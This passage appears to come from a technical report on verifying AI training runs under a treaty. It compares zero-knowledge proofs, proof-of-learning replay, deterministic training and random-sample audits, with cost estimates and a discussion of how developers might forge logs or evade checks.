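A treaty might require test results instead of a training history. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prove a benchmark score without revealing the weights. The developer publishes the score with a hash of the weights, and proves that the model with this hash produced the answers that were scored. The public then knows that a model with this score exists and that the developer has it. South and colleagues consider this enough to confirm a scientific result but "insufficient for models being deployed in the real world", because a provider can earn the score with one model and serve its customers another. It might do so simply to reduce its running costs.

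Their remedy is to prove that the model committed to by the same hash gives the deployed answers. The provider can answer immediately and deliver the proof later, or users can challenge a random selection of answers. If a provider uses the wrong model for 5% of its answers, 60 random challenges have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. The provider can't produce a valid proof for such an answer unless the committed model would have given the same answer.

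The comparison needs some tolerance, though. Companies usually serve models that calculate in floating-point numbers, while zkLLMPoT, for example, proves results for a copy of the weights rounded to integers. Outputs can also vary through randomness. South and colleagues therefore accept a match within accuracy bounds, but this might also mean accepting a slightly altered model. A challenge also covers only the model, unless R includes the filters, instructions and software tools that the provider has added to it.

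### What early commitments can fix

Much of this depends on the order of events, which a treaty can prescribe. Rights-holders sign their data when they license it. The developer commits to the dataset before training, then derives the starting weights and the order of the data from public random bits released after that commitment. During the run, it publishes commitments to its checkpoints. It commits to the final weights before the auditor chooses any tests. Later, it must answer random challenges about the deployed model, and its answers are checked against the same commitment.

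A developer bound by these rules can't clean up its dataset later or fit the model to the test, and it can't easily serve the public a different model. To pass off a forbidden model as compliant, it would have to prepare the false history before it had the forbidden weights, then find a run in a prescribed order that happened to end in those weights. In practice, it would also have to train a compliant model, so it would have to pay for a second run and find the chips for it. Each of these measures already exists in at least one of the systems above, but nobody seems to have combined them for a large model.

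Early commitments help less against false licences and laundered text, since a developer can commit to those on time too. They also don't help with a model that is never released. A developer could train a compliant model, prove every step, and serve it to the public, while its own researchers or its government use another. Random challenges wouldn't catch the second model, because they depend on someone outside receiving a model's answers.

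## Estimating the cost of a zero-knowledge proof of training

The relations that establish the most about a training run cover every step of it, so the prover has to do extra computation for each step. With current systems for large models, the overhead is mostly between a few hundred and about ten thousand times the computation being proved. Knowing where this overhead arises helps a reader tell which parts of it engineers might remove and whether a quoted figure applies to training at all.

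### Why a proof costs more than the computation

Developers train models in floating point, which keeps a few significant digits and rounds off the rest, but proof systems need exact equations. To prove a training step, the prover must therefore first scale and round each value to an integer, then treat the integers as elements of a finite field. The field is usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with sums and products that wrap around at p. In many systems, p has about 256 bits. A graphics processor (GPU) works with 32-bit integers, so multiplying two 256-bit numbers the ordinary way takes 8 × 8 = 64 small multiplications, plus more to wrap the result. Newer systems avoid most of this work by using fields of 31 to 64 bits. But the fastest circuits on an AI chip, its tensor cores, multiply matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and Xia and colleagues note that provers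 did not use them until very recently.

The witness is also much larger than the model because it includes every intermediate value, most of which an ordinary training run soon overwrites. For example, a language model computes scores for pairs of tokens in a text. With 32 layers and 32 sets of comparisons per layer, it computes about 4.3 billion scores for a text of 2,048 tokens, and four times as many for a text twice as long. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, roughly 200 times the 14 gigabytes that the weights take up in a 16-bit format.

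The prover then has to commit to this data so that it can't change any values after seeing the verifier's questions. Some systems build a Merkle tree over an encoded copy of the data. Others multiply each value by a point on an elliptic curve and add up the results. Either way, the prover must process every number. For one table of 2^28 (about 268 million) numbers, committing and proving took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. Later, the prover must open the commitments, proving that the values it uses match them.

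The prover's computation has to fit in memory. Xia and colleagues found that proving a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens took more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has, but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one. The 7-billion-weight step fits on one GPU only because the prover handles the layers one at a time. DeepProve, a system for proving text generation, needed 260 gigabytes of the host computer's memory for a model with just 270 million weights.

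### Sumcheck and lookup arguments

The prover must also show that the committed values fit together. Most of the arithmetic in a model is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum. The sumcheck protocol proves a claim about a long sum without making the verifier add it up. Suppose the committed table is 3, 5, 2, 7 and the prover claims that the total is 17. (Real systems do the same arithmetic in a finite field.)

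1. The prover adds up each half of the table, which gives 8 and 9, and sends the straight line 8 + X, which has these values at X = 0 and X = 1. The verifier checks that 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 10. The line has the value 18 there, so 18 is the new total to prove. The prover folds the table by drawing a line through each matching pair of entries and reading it off at 10. The pair 3 and 2 gives 3 + 10 × (2 − 3) = −7, and the pair 5 and 7 gives 5 + 10 × (7 − 5) = 25. These do add up to 18.
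3. They repeat this until one number remains. If the next random number is 4, the result is −7 + 4 × 32 = 121. The prover then uses the commitment to prove that the original table really folds to 121.

If the prover had falsely claimed a total of 18 at the start, it would have had to send a false line. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line and the true one almost certainly have different values at a random point from a large field. The claim carried into the next round is then also false, and the opening at the end reveals this.

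A table with a billion entries takes 30 rounds. The table halves each round, so the prover handles about two billion entries in all. In a matrix product, each term multiplies an entry of one matrix by an entry of the other, so the lines become parabolas. Proving the product can take far fewer operations than computing it. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the sumcheck only has to pass over tables of about 17 million entries. Matrix multiplication therefore does not have to account for most of the work in the proof, even though it accounts for most of the work in training.

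Exponentials and square roots are harder, because they don't reduce to a few sums and products. For these, the parties agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the prover gives a lookup argument, a proof that every pair it used is in the table. One common method turns each pair into a single number and compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 2, 5 and 7, and the prover used 2 twice and 5 once. Then, for a random number r:

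1/(r−2) + 1/(r−2) + 1/(r−5) = 2/(r−2) + 1/(r−5) + 0/(r−7)

The left side has a term for each use, and the right side has a term for each table entry, with the number of times it was used as the numerator. If the prover had used a 4, the left side would include 1/(r−4), which nothing on the right can match, so the two sides would differ for almost every r. The method needs a division for every use, and division in a finite field is slow. Each of the 4.3 billion scores above goes through an exponential, so the number of uses is large.

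Which of these steps takes longest depends on the system and the length of the text. Xia and colleagues timed six provers. In VeriLoRA, which proves low-rank fine-tuning, opening the commitments took 46.7% of the time for a 7-billion-weight model and a text of 64 tokens, but 26.1% for 2,048 tokens. Lookups took between 27% and 39% of the time. In zkLLM, which proves a forward pass (running the model once over a text), computing the witness took longest at 2,048 tokens, at 44% of the time.

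### What the measurements cover

Proofs of complete training steps exist only for small models. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one step for an image network with about 10 million weights, according to Liang and colleagues. At that speed, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days. Liang and colleagues also cite a system that proves a developer added enough noise during training to protect individual records. That proof can take about 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures.

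Xia and colleagues collected the following figures from each system's developers. The figures aren't directly comparable because the systems differ in hardware, number formats and security levels.

| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | One low-rank fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | 122 to 249 s |
| VFT | One low-rank fine-tuning step | Not reported | 2 to 4 GPUs | 16.8 to 31.2 s |
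| zkLLM | One forward pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 803 s |
| DeepProve | A whole generated text | 124 million | CPU server | 0.34 to 0.47 s per token |
| Attestable (vendor's figure, from its blog) | Generated text | 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 0.019 s per token |

VeriLoRA's developers put its overhead at about 1,000. Xia and colleagues measured 11,100 for the same system with a 7-billion-weight model and 2,048 tokens, but this looks too high. Their proof took 253 seconds, so an overhead of 11,100 would mean that the training step without the proof took 23 milliseconds. A forward pass alone needs about 2.9 × 10^13 FLOP, which takes 92 milliseconds even at the A100's top speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A fine-tuning step needs about twice as much computation, so the overhead should be no more than about 1,400, which is close to the developers' figure.

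The study's ratio for zkLLM, by contrast, seems too low. The study gives an overhead of 249 times for proving one layer of a 7-billion-weight model, which implies that the computation takes 0.19 seconds without a proof. That is far too long for one layer but about right for all 32. If the 0.19 seconds does cover the whole model, proving the whole model has an overhead of about 8,000 times.

### Where the factor of 500,000 comes from

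The highest estimate comes from a footnote by Baker and colleagues, who call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They took zkLLM's proving time of 803 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model and assumed it covered one token. In an ordinary benchmark, the same model produced 668 tokens per second on the same kind of GPU. Multiplying the two figures implies that proving takes about 536,000 times as long as running the model, which they round to 500,000.

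But Xia and colleagues point out that the 803 seconds cover all 2,048 tokens of a text. That is 0.39 seconds per token, which lowers the overhead to about 260.

This corrected figure is probably too low for training. A 13-billion-weight model running at 668 tokens per second uses only about 6% of an A100's top speed. Training uses much more because it processes whole texts at once. At half the top speed, a plain forward pass over 2,048 tokens takes about 0.34 seconds, which makes the overhead about 2,400 times. So the footnote's estimate seems to be around 200 times too high. It also concerns running a finished model, which has no gradients or weight updates to prove.

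### The price of proving a $100 million run

If an hour of proving hardware costs as much as an hour of training hardware, the price of a full proof is simply the price of the run times the overhead:

| Overhead | Basis | Price of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | VeriLoRA's developers, fine-tuning | $100 billion |
| 2,400 | zkLLM's reported time, chip at half speed | $240 billion |
| 8,000 | Xia and colleagues' zkLLM test, scaled to the whole model | $800 billion |
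| 500,000 | Baker and colleagues | $50 trillion |

At an overhead of 1,000, proving a 90-day training run would take almost 250 years on the same cluster. More chips would shorten the time but not lower the cost. Nobody will spend $100 billion to prove how a $100 million model was trained, so even the lowest of these overheads rules out a full proof today. The difference between the overheads matters more if the prover only has to prove a small part of the run. Proving one ten-thousandth of the run would cost $10 million at an overhead of 1,000 and $5 billion at 500,000.

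The lowest figure comes from low-rank fine-tuning and doesn't apply to pre-training, in which a developer trains all the weights from a random start. Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original weights fixed, so VeriLoRA can commit to them once, which takes 156 to 554 seconds, and reuse the commitment at every step. Pre-training changes every weight at every step, and making a new commitment each time would double or triple the proving time that VeriLoRA reports per step. The proof would also have to cover a gradient for every weight, and usually two more numbers per weight that the training program uses to adjust the size of each update.

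VeriLoRA's largest measured step processes 2,048 tokens, while a pre-training step for a large model may process millions. The work that depends on the number of weights happens once per step, so pre-training would spread it over many more tokens. But new AI chips make plain training cheaper, partly through low-precision formats that provers can't easily use, and this raises the overhead. The overhead for pre-training could therefore be higher or lower than 1,000. None of the systems in Xia and colleagues' review has proved a pre-training step of a large language model.

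### Figures that make the cost look small

Checking a proof is usually much quicker than making one, so a claim about "proofs in milliseconds" may refer only to checking. VFT's proofs take less than 0.2 seconds to check, but up to 31 seconds per step to produce. Checking can also be slow. Checking one VeriLoRA step for a 7-billion-weight model took 39.7 seconds, far longer than it would take to run the step.

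Another mistake is to treat the time needed to prove one forward pass as the time needed to prove a whole training run. zkLLM takes under 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model, but training such a model on 2 trillion tokens involves almost a billion forward passes on sequences of the same length. Proving them all would take about 25,000 years on one A100, or two and a half years on 10,000 of them, not counting the gradients and weight updates. Liang and colleagues report times of 41 to 59 seconds for zkLLMPoT on models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, but these cover only some of the operations in a single forward pass.

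Proof size can also mislead about how much computation the prover needs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a survey, explains that each of Kaizen's proofs also certifies the one before it, so the final proof stays the same size however long the training run. But the prover still has to prove every step, and Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that any method that proves the whole training process requires work proportional to the number of steps.

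Claims about very large models need the most care. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, presents ZK-DeepSeek, a version of the language model DeepSeek-V3 adapted for proofs, and says the framework can support the model's 671 billion weights. The paper gives no proving time for the whole model, only for separate components run on an input of 24 rows. One component multiplies a 24 × 7,168 matrix by a 7,168 × 512 weight matrix. Proving this multiplication took 204,138 seconds, or nearly 57 hours, and checking the proof took a third of a second.

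That weight matrix holds about 3.7 million weights, roughly one 180,000th of the model. The part of the proof that deals with the weights took most of the 57 hours. If the time for that part grew in proportion to the number of weights, it would take about 1,100 years for the full model on Wang's workstation. The prover could reuse this part when it ran the same model again, but not in training, because the weights keep changing. Wang's prover ran on an ordinary processor, and he expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster. He acknowledges that verifying a language model this way remains computationally intensive, but concludes that verifiable AI is "already within reach".

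Wang's paper also shows that a growth formula is a poor guide to how much computation a proof takes. To multiply an a × n matrix by an n × b matrix, a simple proof needs a number of constraints (equations to prove) proportional to a × n × b, while Wang's method needs a number proportional to an + nb. For the matrices above, this reduces the number of constraints from 88 million to 3.8 million, a factor of about 23. But these formulas leave out the computation needed for each constraint. The workstation's GPU could do the plain multiplication in well under a millisecond, so the overhead was still a factor of more than 200 million.

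### Faster provers and special chips

Provers have improved a great deal. The 2023 survey reports that a proof for VGG16, an image network, takes over a decade with Groth16, a general-purpose proof system, and that a specialised system called vCNN is 18,000 times more efficient, which would reduce a decade to about five hours. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, January 2023), a white paper from Modulus Labs, tested six proof systems on multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. The following year, zkLLM's developers reported their proof for a model with 13 billion weights. For GPT-2, a small language model, the reported proving time per token fell from about 0.68 seconds with zkGPT in 2025 to about 0.30 seconds with zkAgent in 2026, both on CPU servers.

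The vendor's figure in the table would be another big advance. Attestable reports a time per token about 20 times shorter than zkLLM's, for a model more than twice as large, though on a faster chip. That is still only 53 tokens per second. Without proofs, an H100 at full speed could process about 16,000 tokens per second, assuming that every weight is used for each token, so proving is about 300 times slower. At that rate, a proof of the $100 million run would cost $30 billion, not counting gradients and updates.

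Specialized hardware could make proving even more efficient. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty designs, some with reported gains of over 1,000 times compared with ordinary processors. But provers for large models already run on GPUs, and the dedicated chips in the review improve on GPUs by only about 5 to 46 times. One project, TensorZKP, used the tensor cores of existing GPUs and reported a gain of 36 times over a conventional GPU prover. Only three of the twenty designs were tested on neural networks, and those were small image networks.

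Making one operation faster also speeds up the complete proof by a smaller factor. Chimera, a GPU system, made the sumcheck eight times faster, but the complete proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. If lookups take 39% of the time, as in one of the VeriLoRA tests, eliminating that time entirely would make the proof only 1.6 times faster. Software changes can also produce almost no net speedup. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM intended to speed it up, and the proving time went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

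A more radical option is to train models in an integer format that the proof system can use directly. Ordinary training would then produce much of the witness as a by-product, but it is unknown whether large models would train well in such a format. Better chips alone wouldn't be enough. The largest reported speedup over a GPU among the dedicated chips in the review is 46-fold. If a chip sped up a complete training proof by that much, an overhead of 1,000 would fall to about 22, and proving the $100 million run would still cost $2.2 billion.

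## Checking training by replaying parts of it: proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning checks a training run by replaying part of it. Repeating a training step costs about as much as running it the first time, so replaying 1% of a $100 million run costs about $1 million. A zero-knowledge proof of the same steps would cost about $1 billion if proving a step costs 1,000 times as much as running it. However, proof-of-learning lacks the secrecy of a zero-knowledge proof, and its original version had no proof that it was secure.

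### The scheme of 2021

Jia and colleagues wanted a scheme that leaves training as it is, except that the developer keeps a log. It works as follows:

1. The prover trains as usual and saves the weights every k steps. For every step, it records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. A timestamp stops anyone else from claiming to have published the log first.
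3. The verifier runs a statistical test on the starting weights, to see whether they look like random draws from the distribution that the prover named. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs a log of its own.
4. For each epoch (one pass through the training data), the verifier calculates how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and selects the Q largest moves.
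5. The verifier loads the checkpoint before each selected move, repeats the k steps with the logged batches, and compares its result with the next logged checkpoint. It accepts if the distance between them is at most a threshold, δ.

The test in step 3 is meant to catch a prover that passes off finished weights as starting weights. Step 4 is also meant to expose forgeries. Honest updates tend to be small, so Jia and colleagues expected a forged log to contain an unusually large one, which a verifier who can run only a few replays should check first.

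Suppose a run has 10 epochs of 1,000 steps each, with a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the verifier replays one interval per epoch. It then repeats 1,000 of the 10,000 steps, but it sees a larger share of the data. Each example has a 10% chance per epoch of falling into a replayed interval, so by Jia and colleagues' formula, the verifier can expect to see 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, of the training set. The share is smaller for large language models, which train on most of their text only once.

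Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a log that passes verification takes at least as much computation as honest training. That would be enough in a dispute over a stolen model, because a thief gains little if he has to pay for a full training run. It is less useful for a treaty, because a government that has secretly trained a forbidden model may be willing to pay for a second run to hide the first. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the treaty problem as closer to "proof-of-training-data", the version by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud in which the prover has to show what data it used.

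### Why the same step gives different weights

The threshold is necessary because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. In 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits, (10^8 + 10^−6) − 10^8 comes out as 0, because adding a millionth to a hundred million leaves it unchanged. Doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 10^−6.

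A gradient is a sum of many contributions, which the processing units of a GPU calculate in parallel. In the fastest programs, each unit adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition therefore varies from run to run, which changes the last digits of the result. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that when such programs calculated the gradients for attention (the part of a language model that compares tokens with each other), they repeated their results exactly for at most 8% of the input sizes tested.

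A developer can fix the order of additions on one type of chip, but another type has a different number of processing units and splits the same sum differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU. Across three types, the models diverged, even with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes results that vary unpredictably from results that differ only between setups, which a verifier could in principle reproduce by imitating the other machine. *Hawkeye* (2026) attempts to reproduce GPU arithmetic.

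These differences start out tiny, but they grow because each step begins with the weights from the previous one. So δ has to be large enough to cover the noise from k steps, but much smaller than the distance between two models trained separately. The verifier can't distinguish a deliberate change within δ from noise. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes one test setting in which the weights could differ by 10% after 100 steps and still pass. Each replay also restarts from the logged weights, so the deviations the verifier accepts in successive intervals can add up.

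A lower threshold catches more forgeries but rejects more honest provers. Fang and colleagues prove that there is a lowest threshold that still accepts a given share of honest steps, and a highest threshold that keeps accepted forgeries below a given rate. If the first is higher than the second, no threshold meets both requirements. The researchers couldn't say how to calculate the best threshold for a real run, because the noise depends on the software, the chip and the stage of training.

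### The attacks

In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) refuted the assumption that forging a log takes at least as much computation as training. Their forged logs passed the check and, in most of their tests, took less computation than an honest run. Fang and colleagues, a team that included most of the scheme's designers, then found forgeries that took much less computation and worked across different settings. These forgeries succeeded because the check's fixed threshold did not match the real noise and the largest updates did not represent the rest of the run.

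The two teams disagree about how much the earlier attacks proved. Fang and colleagues could not get one of them to work, and say another succeeds only if the attacker chooses a setting that the verifier should control. They also report that a threshold that scales with the size of each update stopped every attack known at the time, including their own. This is some evidence that the scheme can be repaired, but the original version had also resisted every attack its designers tried and was broken in less than a year.

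### Why nobody has proved it secure

Cryptographers usually support a security claim with a reduction, an argument that anyone who could cheat could also solve a problem that mathematicians have long failed to solve. In the number game described earlier, for example, cheating reliably is as hard as calculating the secret x.

Proof-of-learning has no security argument that covers every way of forging a training log. Jia and colleagues analysed one method, working backwards from the final weights, and argued that it takes at least as much computation as training. They also discussed several other strategies and tested some of them. But a forger could use a method nobody has thought of yet, and we can infer little from failed attempts about how much computation a new method would need.

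According to Fang and colleagues, a provable version would need three things that nobody had in 2022:

- a model of the noise that is precise enough to set the tightest workable threshold;
- a way to select a few steps whose correctness implies that all the others are correct;
- a proof that knowing the final weights does not make it cheaper to construct a training history for them.

The last of these is an open problem in learning theory. Training can end in many different sets of weights, and nobody knows whether someone who already has one of them can find a shortcut to it. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably robust scheme requires a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

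A treaty can avoid some of these problems. If replays match exactly, the verifier doesn't need a model of the noise. If the verifier picks steps at random after the prover has committed to the log, the prover can't limit the check to honest steps, although the verifier still has only some probability of catching a false one. Fang and colleagues consider commitments a promising direction, and the early commitments described above make it harder to work back from the final weights.

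### Successors

Choi and colleagues combine partial replay with a low-compute test of the whole log. Models tend to overfit temporarily to the data they have just seen, so a checkpoint should do noticeably better on the batches logged just before it than on later batches. The verifier can check this by running the model on both, without calculating any gradients. Testing every segment of the log also helps against a prover that splices together pieces of different runs, where only the splice is false. Baker and colleagues point out that replaying random samples could easily miss the splice, and consider low-compute tests on all segments a better defence.

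Srivastava and colleagues say the procedure is immune to several of the known attacks on proof-of-learning. They add that it does not extend to reinforcement learning, and that models may not always overfit in the way it relies on.

Baker and colleagues extend the idea to AI inference and other kinds of computing. Replaying the declared program shows that it produces the declared result, and extra constraints are meant to ensure that no other declaration would fit. For training, these constraints include that the data must be in a verifiably random order and that the code must have the structure of gradient descent. A model in large-scale use would also need a declared training history.

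Srivastava and colleagues instead make the two runs match. Their scheme is called "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless an auditor objects. An auditor repeats the whole run, and the trainer and auditor each put hashes of their checkpoints into a Merkle tree. If the roots match, the audit ends. Otherwise, they compare hashes down the tree until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint to see who is right.

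To get the same results on different GPUs, the trainer and auditor both compute in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. Rounding usually removes the small differences between GPUs, but not when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

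Srivastava and colleagues used this method to train an image network with 23 million weights and to fine-tune GPT-2, which has 117 million. In both cases, they got identical weights on all pairs of three GPU types. The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The GPT-2 log took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step, as the strictest form of proof-of-learning requires. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged decisions per step. For another small image network, one step took six seconds to train and audit, compared with the 22 minutes the researchers cite for a zero-knowledge proof.

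A dishonest trainer could choose its rounding decisions to favour one outcome, but it could select only among models that correct training on the agreed data might have produced. Srivastava and colleagues think this prevents the trainer from planting an arbitrary backdoor, though they leave a full analysis to later work.

The scheme would be hard to use in a treaty for other reasons. Computing in a higher precision would lose much of the speed that developers of large models get from 16-bit and smaller formats. Srivastava and colleagues had also not yet adapted the method to training distributed over many chips. The search through the tree saves work only for the judge. The auditor still repeats the entire run, so auditing a $100 million model would cost at least another $100 million.

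More recent schemes try to reduce storage or the amount of replay. In *SciCheck* (2026), designed for scientific work, the prover commits to all the checkpoints of an epoch with one Merkle root and keeps only the segments that the verifier later draws for checking, so it never has to store more than one epoch's checkpoints. A statistical test screens every run before any replay. *OVIG* (2026) uses signals from the gradients. It also compares replay with hidden markers in the training data, such as watermarks. These markers can show that a developer used certain data, but not that it followed the declared procedure.

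### What exact repetition costs

On chips of the same type, a developer can make training repeat exactly by forcing every sum into a fixed order. This used to slow training considerably, which was a strong objection to replay. Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention, which calculates attention's share of the gradient. In deterministic mode, a processing unit there may have to wait its turn to add its result.

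*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) measured the effect on complete training steps, using a 7-billion-weight language model on eight H100 chips. The table compares its results with measurements from Qiang and colleagues and *FoldAttention*. FlashAttention is a widely used program for calculating attention.

| What was tested | Cost of exact repetition | Source |
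|---|---|---|
| Complete step, texts of 2,048 tokens | 1.6% more time | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Complete step, 4,096 tokens | 3.9% more time | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Complete step, 8,192 tokens | 8.2% more time | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Backward pass of attention only | 23 to 82% more time | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Backward pass, FlashAttention-3 | Up to 37.9% lower throughput | Qiang and colleagues |
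| Backward pass, FlashAttention-3 and -4 | 24% and 19% more time | *FoldAttention* |
| Complete step with FoldAttention, 1 billion weights | Within 0.5% of ordinary programs | *FoldAttention* |

The slowdown is large for attention but small for a complete step because the backward pass of attention is a small part of the step. Its share grows with the length of the text, and so does the overall slowdown. Qiang and colleagues made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times faster by reordering the processing units' work so that they wait less.

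The range of 1.6 to 8.2% comes from one small cluster and a fairly simple way of dividing the work. Larger runs often split each layer across the chips of a server, which then add up their partial results at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the settings that fix the order of this addition cut bandwidth by 64 to 89% for large messages. They estimate that the better of these settings could make each training step take 6 to 10% longer. They expect a small effect elsewhere, because the chips can keep calculating while data moves between them. They propose a custom program to avoid the loss.

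AI companies have their own reason to want exact repetition, which is that it helps them find the cause when a run goes wrong. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in the industry. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, DeepSeek claims in its V4 technical report that its deterministic programs add minimal overhead. These are the companies' own accounts, but they agree reasonably well with the measurements. Proposals that dismiss replay on the grounds that GPUs are inherently random are out of date, at least for replay on the same type of chip.

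### What an exact match establishes, and who sees the data

When replays match exactly, the verifier can set δ to zero and compare hashes. A match shows that the logged program, applied to the logged weights and batch, gives exactly the next logged weights. A zero-knowledge proof of the training step would cover the same condition, but replay checks it with roughly the compute of the original step. Exact replay also reduces storage. One checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights is about 810 gigabytes, so saving every step would fill 81 terabytes in 100 steps. A prover that can regenerate the weights in between needs to keep only occasional checkpoints, provided it also saves the other values that the training program carries from step to step.

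The verifier has to use the same type of chip, the same software and the same order of addition, even if its cluster is much smaller. It also needs a rule for hardware faults, because chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 such events in a run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. If the run has 100,000 steps and each event spoils one of them, a verifier who replays 500 steps of an honest run could find up to five mismatches. Rejecting the run for one mismatch would be unfair, but allowing a few could let a dishonest prover pass off deliberate changes as faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing faults from deliberate changes as an open problem.

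A match also has the same gaps as a zero-knowledge proof of the step. For example, it can't reveal an undeclared run. Some proposals use replay to look for undeclared work, but they apply it to recorded network traffic instead of a log the prover wrote.

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, replay exposes the data and the weights to whoever performs it. Late in a run, a checkpoint's weights are nearly those of the finished model, so replaying even one step can reveal what the developer most wants to protect. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme works only if the developer is willing to show the auditor the weights. Scher and Thiergart propose that the developer give the whole training record to a data centre that both sides trust. They note that replay can check practically every property of a run, including its architecture, settings and data, because the data centre receives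 all of it.

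## Cutting the cost by proving only random samples

Replay is affordable because the verifier repeats only a few steps. A prover can limit a zero-knowledge proof in much the same way, by committing to the whole run while training and afterwards proving only the parts that the verifier picks at random. This is the best reply to the objection that zero-knowledge proofs are too expensive. Liang and colleagues, for instance, turned to proving test results because "naively proving every backward pass" of a large language model is impractical with current techniques, but a verifier who samples doesn't need every backward pass. If proving a computation costs 1,000 times as much as running it, proving one millionth of a $100 million run would cost $100,000, and the verifier still wouldn't see the weights or the data.

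### How many samples it takes

Suppose a fraction f of the entries in a committed record are false. A randomly chosen entry is true with probability 1 − f, so k independent choices all miss the false entries with probability (1 − f)^k. The verifier therefore detects the deviation with probability

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the record, so a thousand samples are as likely to catch a deviation in 1% of the entries whether the record has a million entries or a trillion. This makes sampling well suited to very large runs. To keep the chance of a miss below τ, the verifier needs about ln(1/τ)/f samples, so detecting a deviation that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many samples.

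Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use k = 4,605 by default for each set of values that the auditor samples. The table shows what this achieves.

| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all | Samples needed for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10^−20 | 459 |
| 0.1% | about 1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | about 63% | about 46,000 |
| 0.001% | about 95% | about 460,000 |

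The formula holds only if the prover can't predict or influence which samples are chosen. In *SciCheck*, the choice can depend on the hash of the next block in a public ledger, which doesn't exist until after the prover has committed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the auditor pick a secret random seed before the run and publish a commitment to it. The auditor reveals the seed, which determines every choice, only after signing the final hash of the trainer's record. If the trainer can't produce the data for a selected entry, the auditor has to reject the run. Otherwise, a trainer could claim to have lost the false entries and ask for another draw.

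*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which is about customers checking a commercial fine-tuning service, adds that customers can focus on the parts that worry them most, and that the odds of catching cheating in a single round understate how well spot checks deter it. That seems right for a company that would have to cheat its customers every day, but the argument is less reassuring for a treaty, because a government might need to cheat only once.

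### Violations that touch little of the run

Sampling works well for limits on total compute, because large violations affect many of the training steps. If a developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, a share 1 − 1/α of the steps uses undeclared data, and Q random checks of the steps' inputs all miss those steps with probability α^(−Q). Detecting the violation with 99% probability takes two checks if the developer used ten times the declared data, seven if it used double, and 49 if it used 10% extra. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit on a declared run would cost only about $15,000 to $25,000, including tests for a larger model or extra steps.

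Other violations affect very few steps. Suppose a developer secretly trains a forbidden model, swaps in its weights at step 60,000 of a declared 100,000-step run, and then trains honestly to the end. Only one of the 100,000 steps is false, so an auditor who checks 4,605 random steps misses it about 95% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their protocol as "detection-grade, not universal". Their example of 1,000 sampled steps would catch the swap about 1% of the time.

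A short burst of training on prohibited material is somewhat easier to find. If it takes 100 of the 100,000 steps, 1,000 samples miss it 37% of the time, and 4,605 miss it 1% of the time. Detection is harder if the deviation is also confined to a small part of each step. For example, if a developer falsifies one of 126 layers in 1% of the steps, a check of one random operation has about a 1 in 12,600 chance of hitting a falsified one. Even 10,000 checks miss the deviation about 45% of the time.

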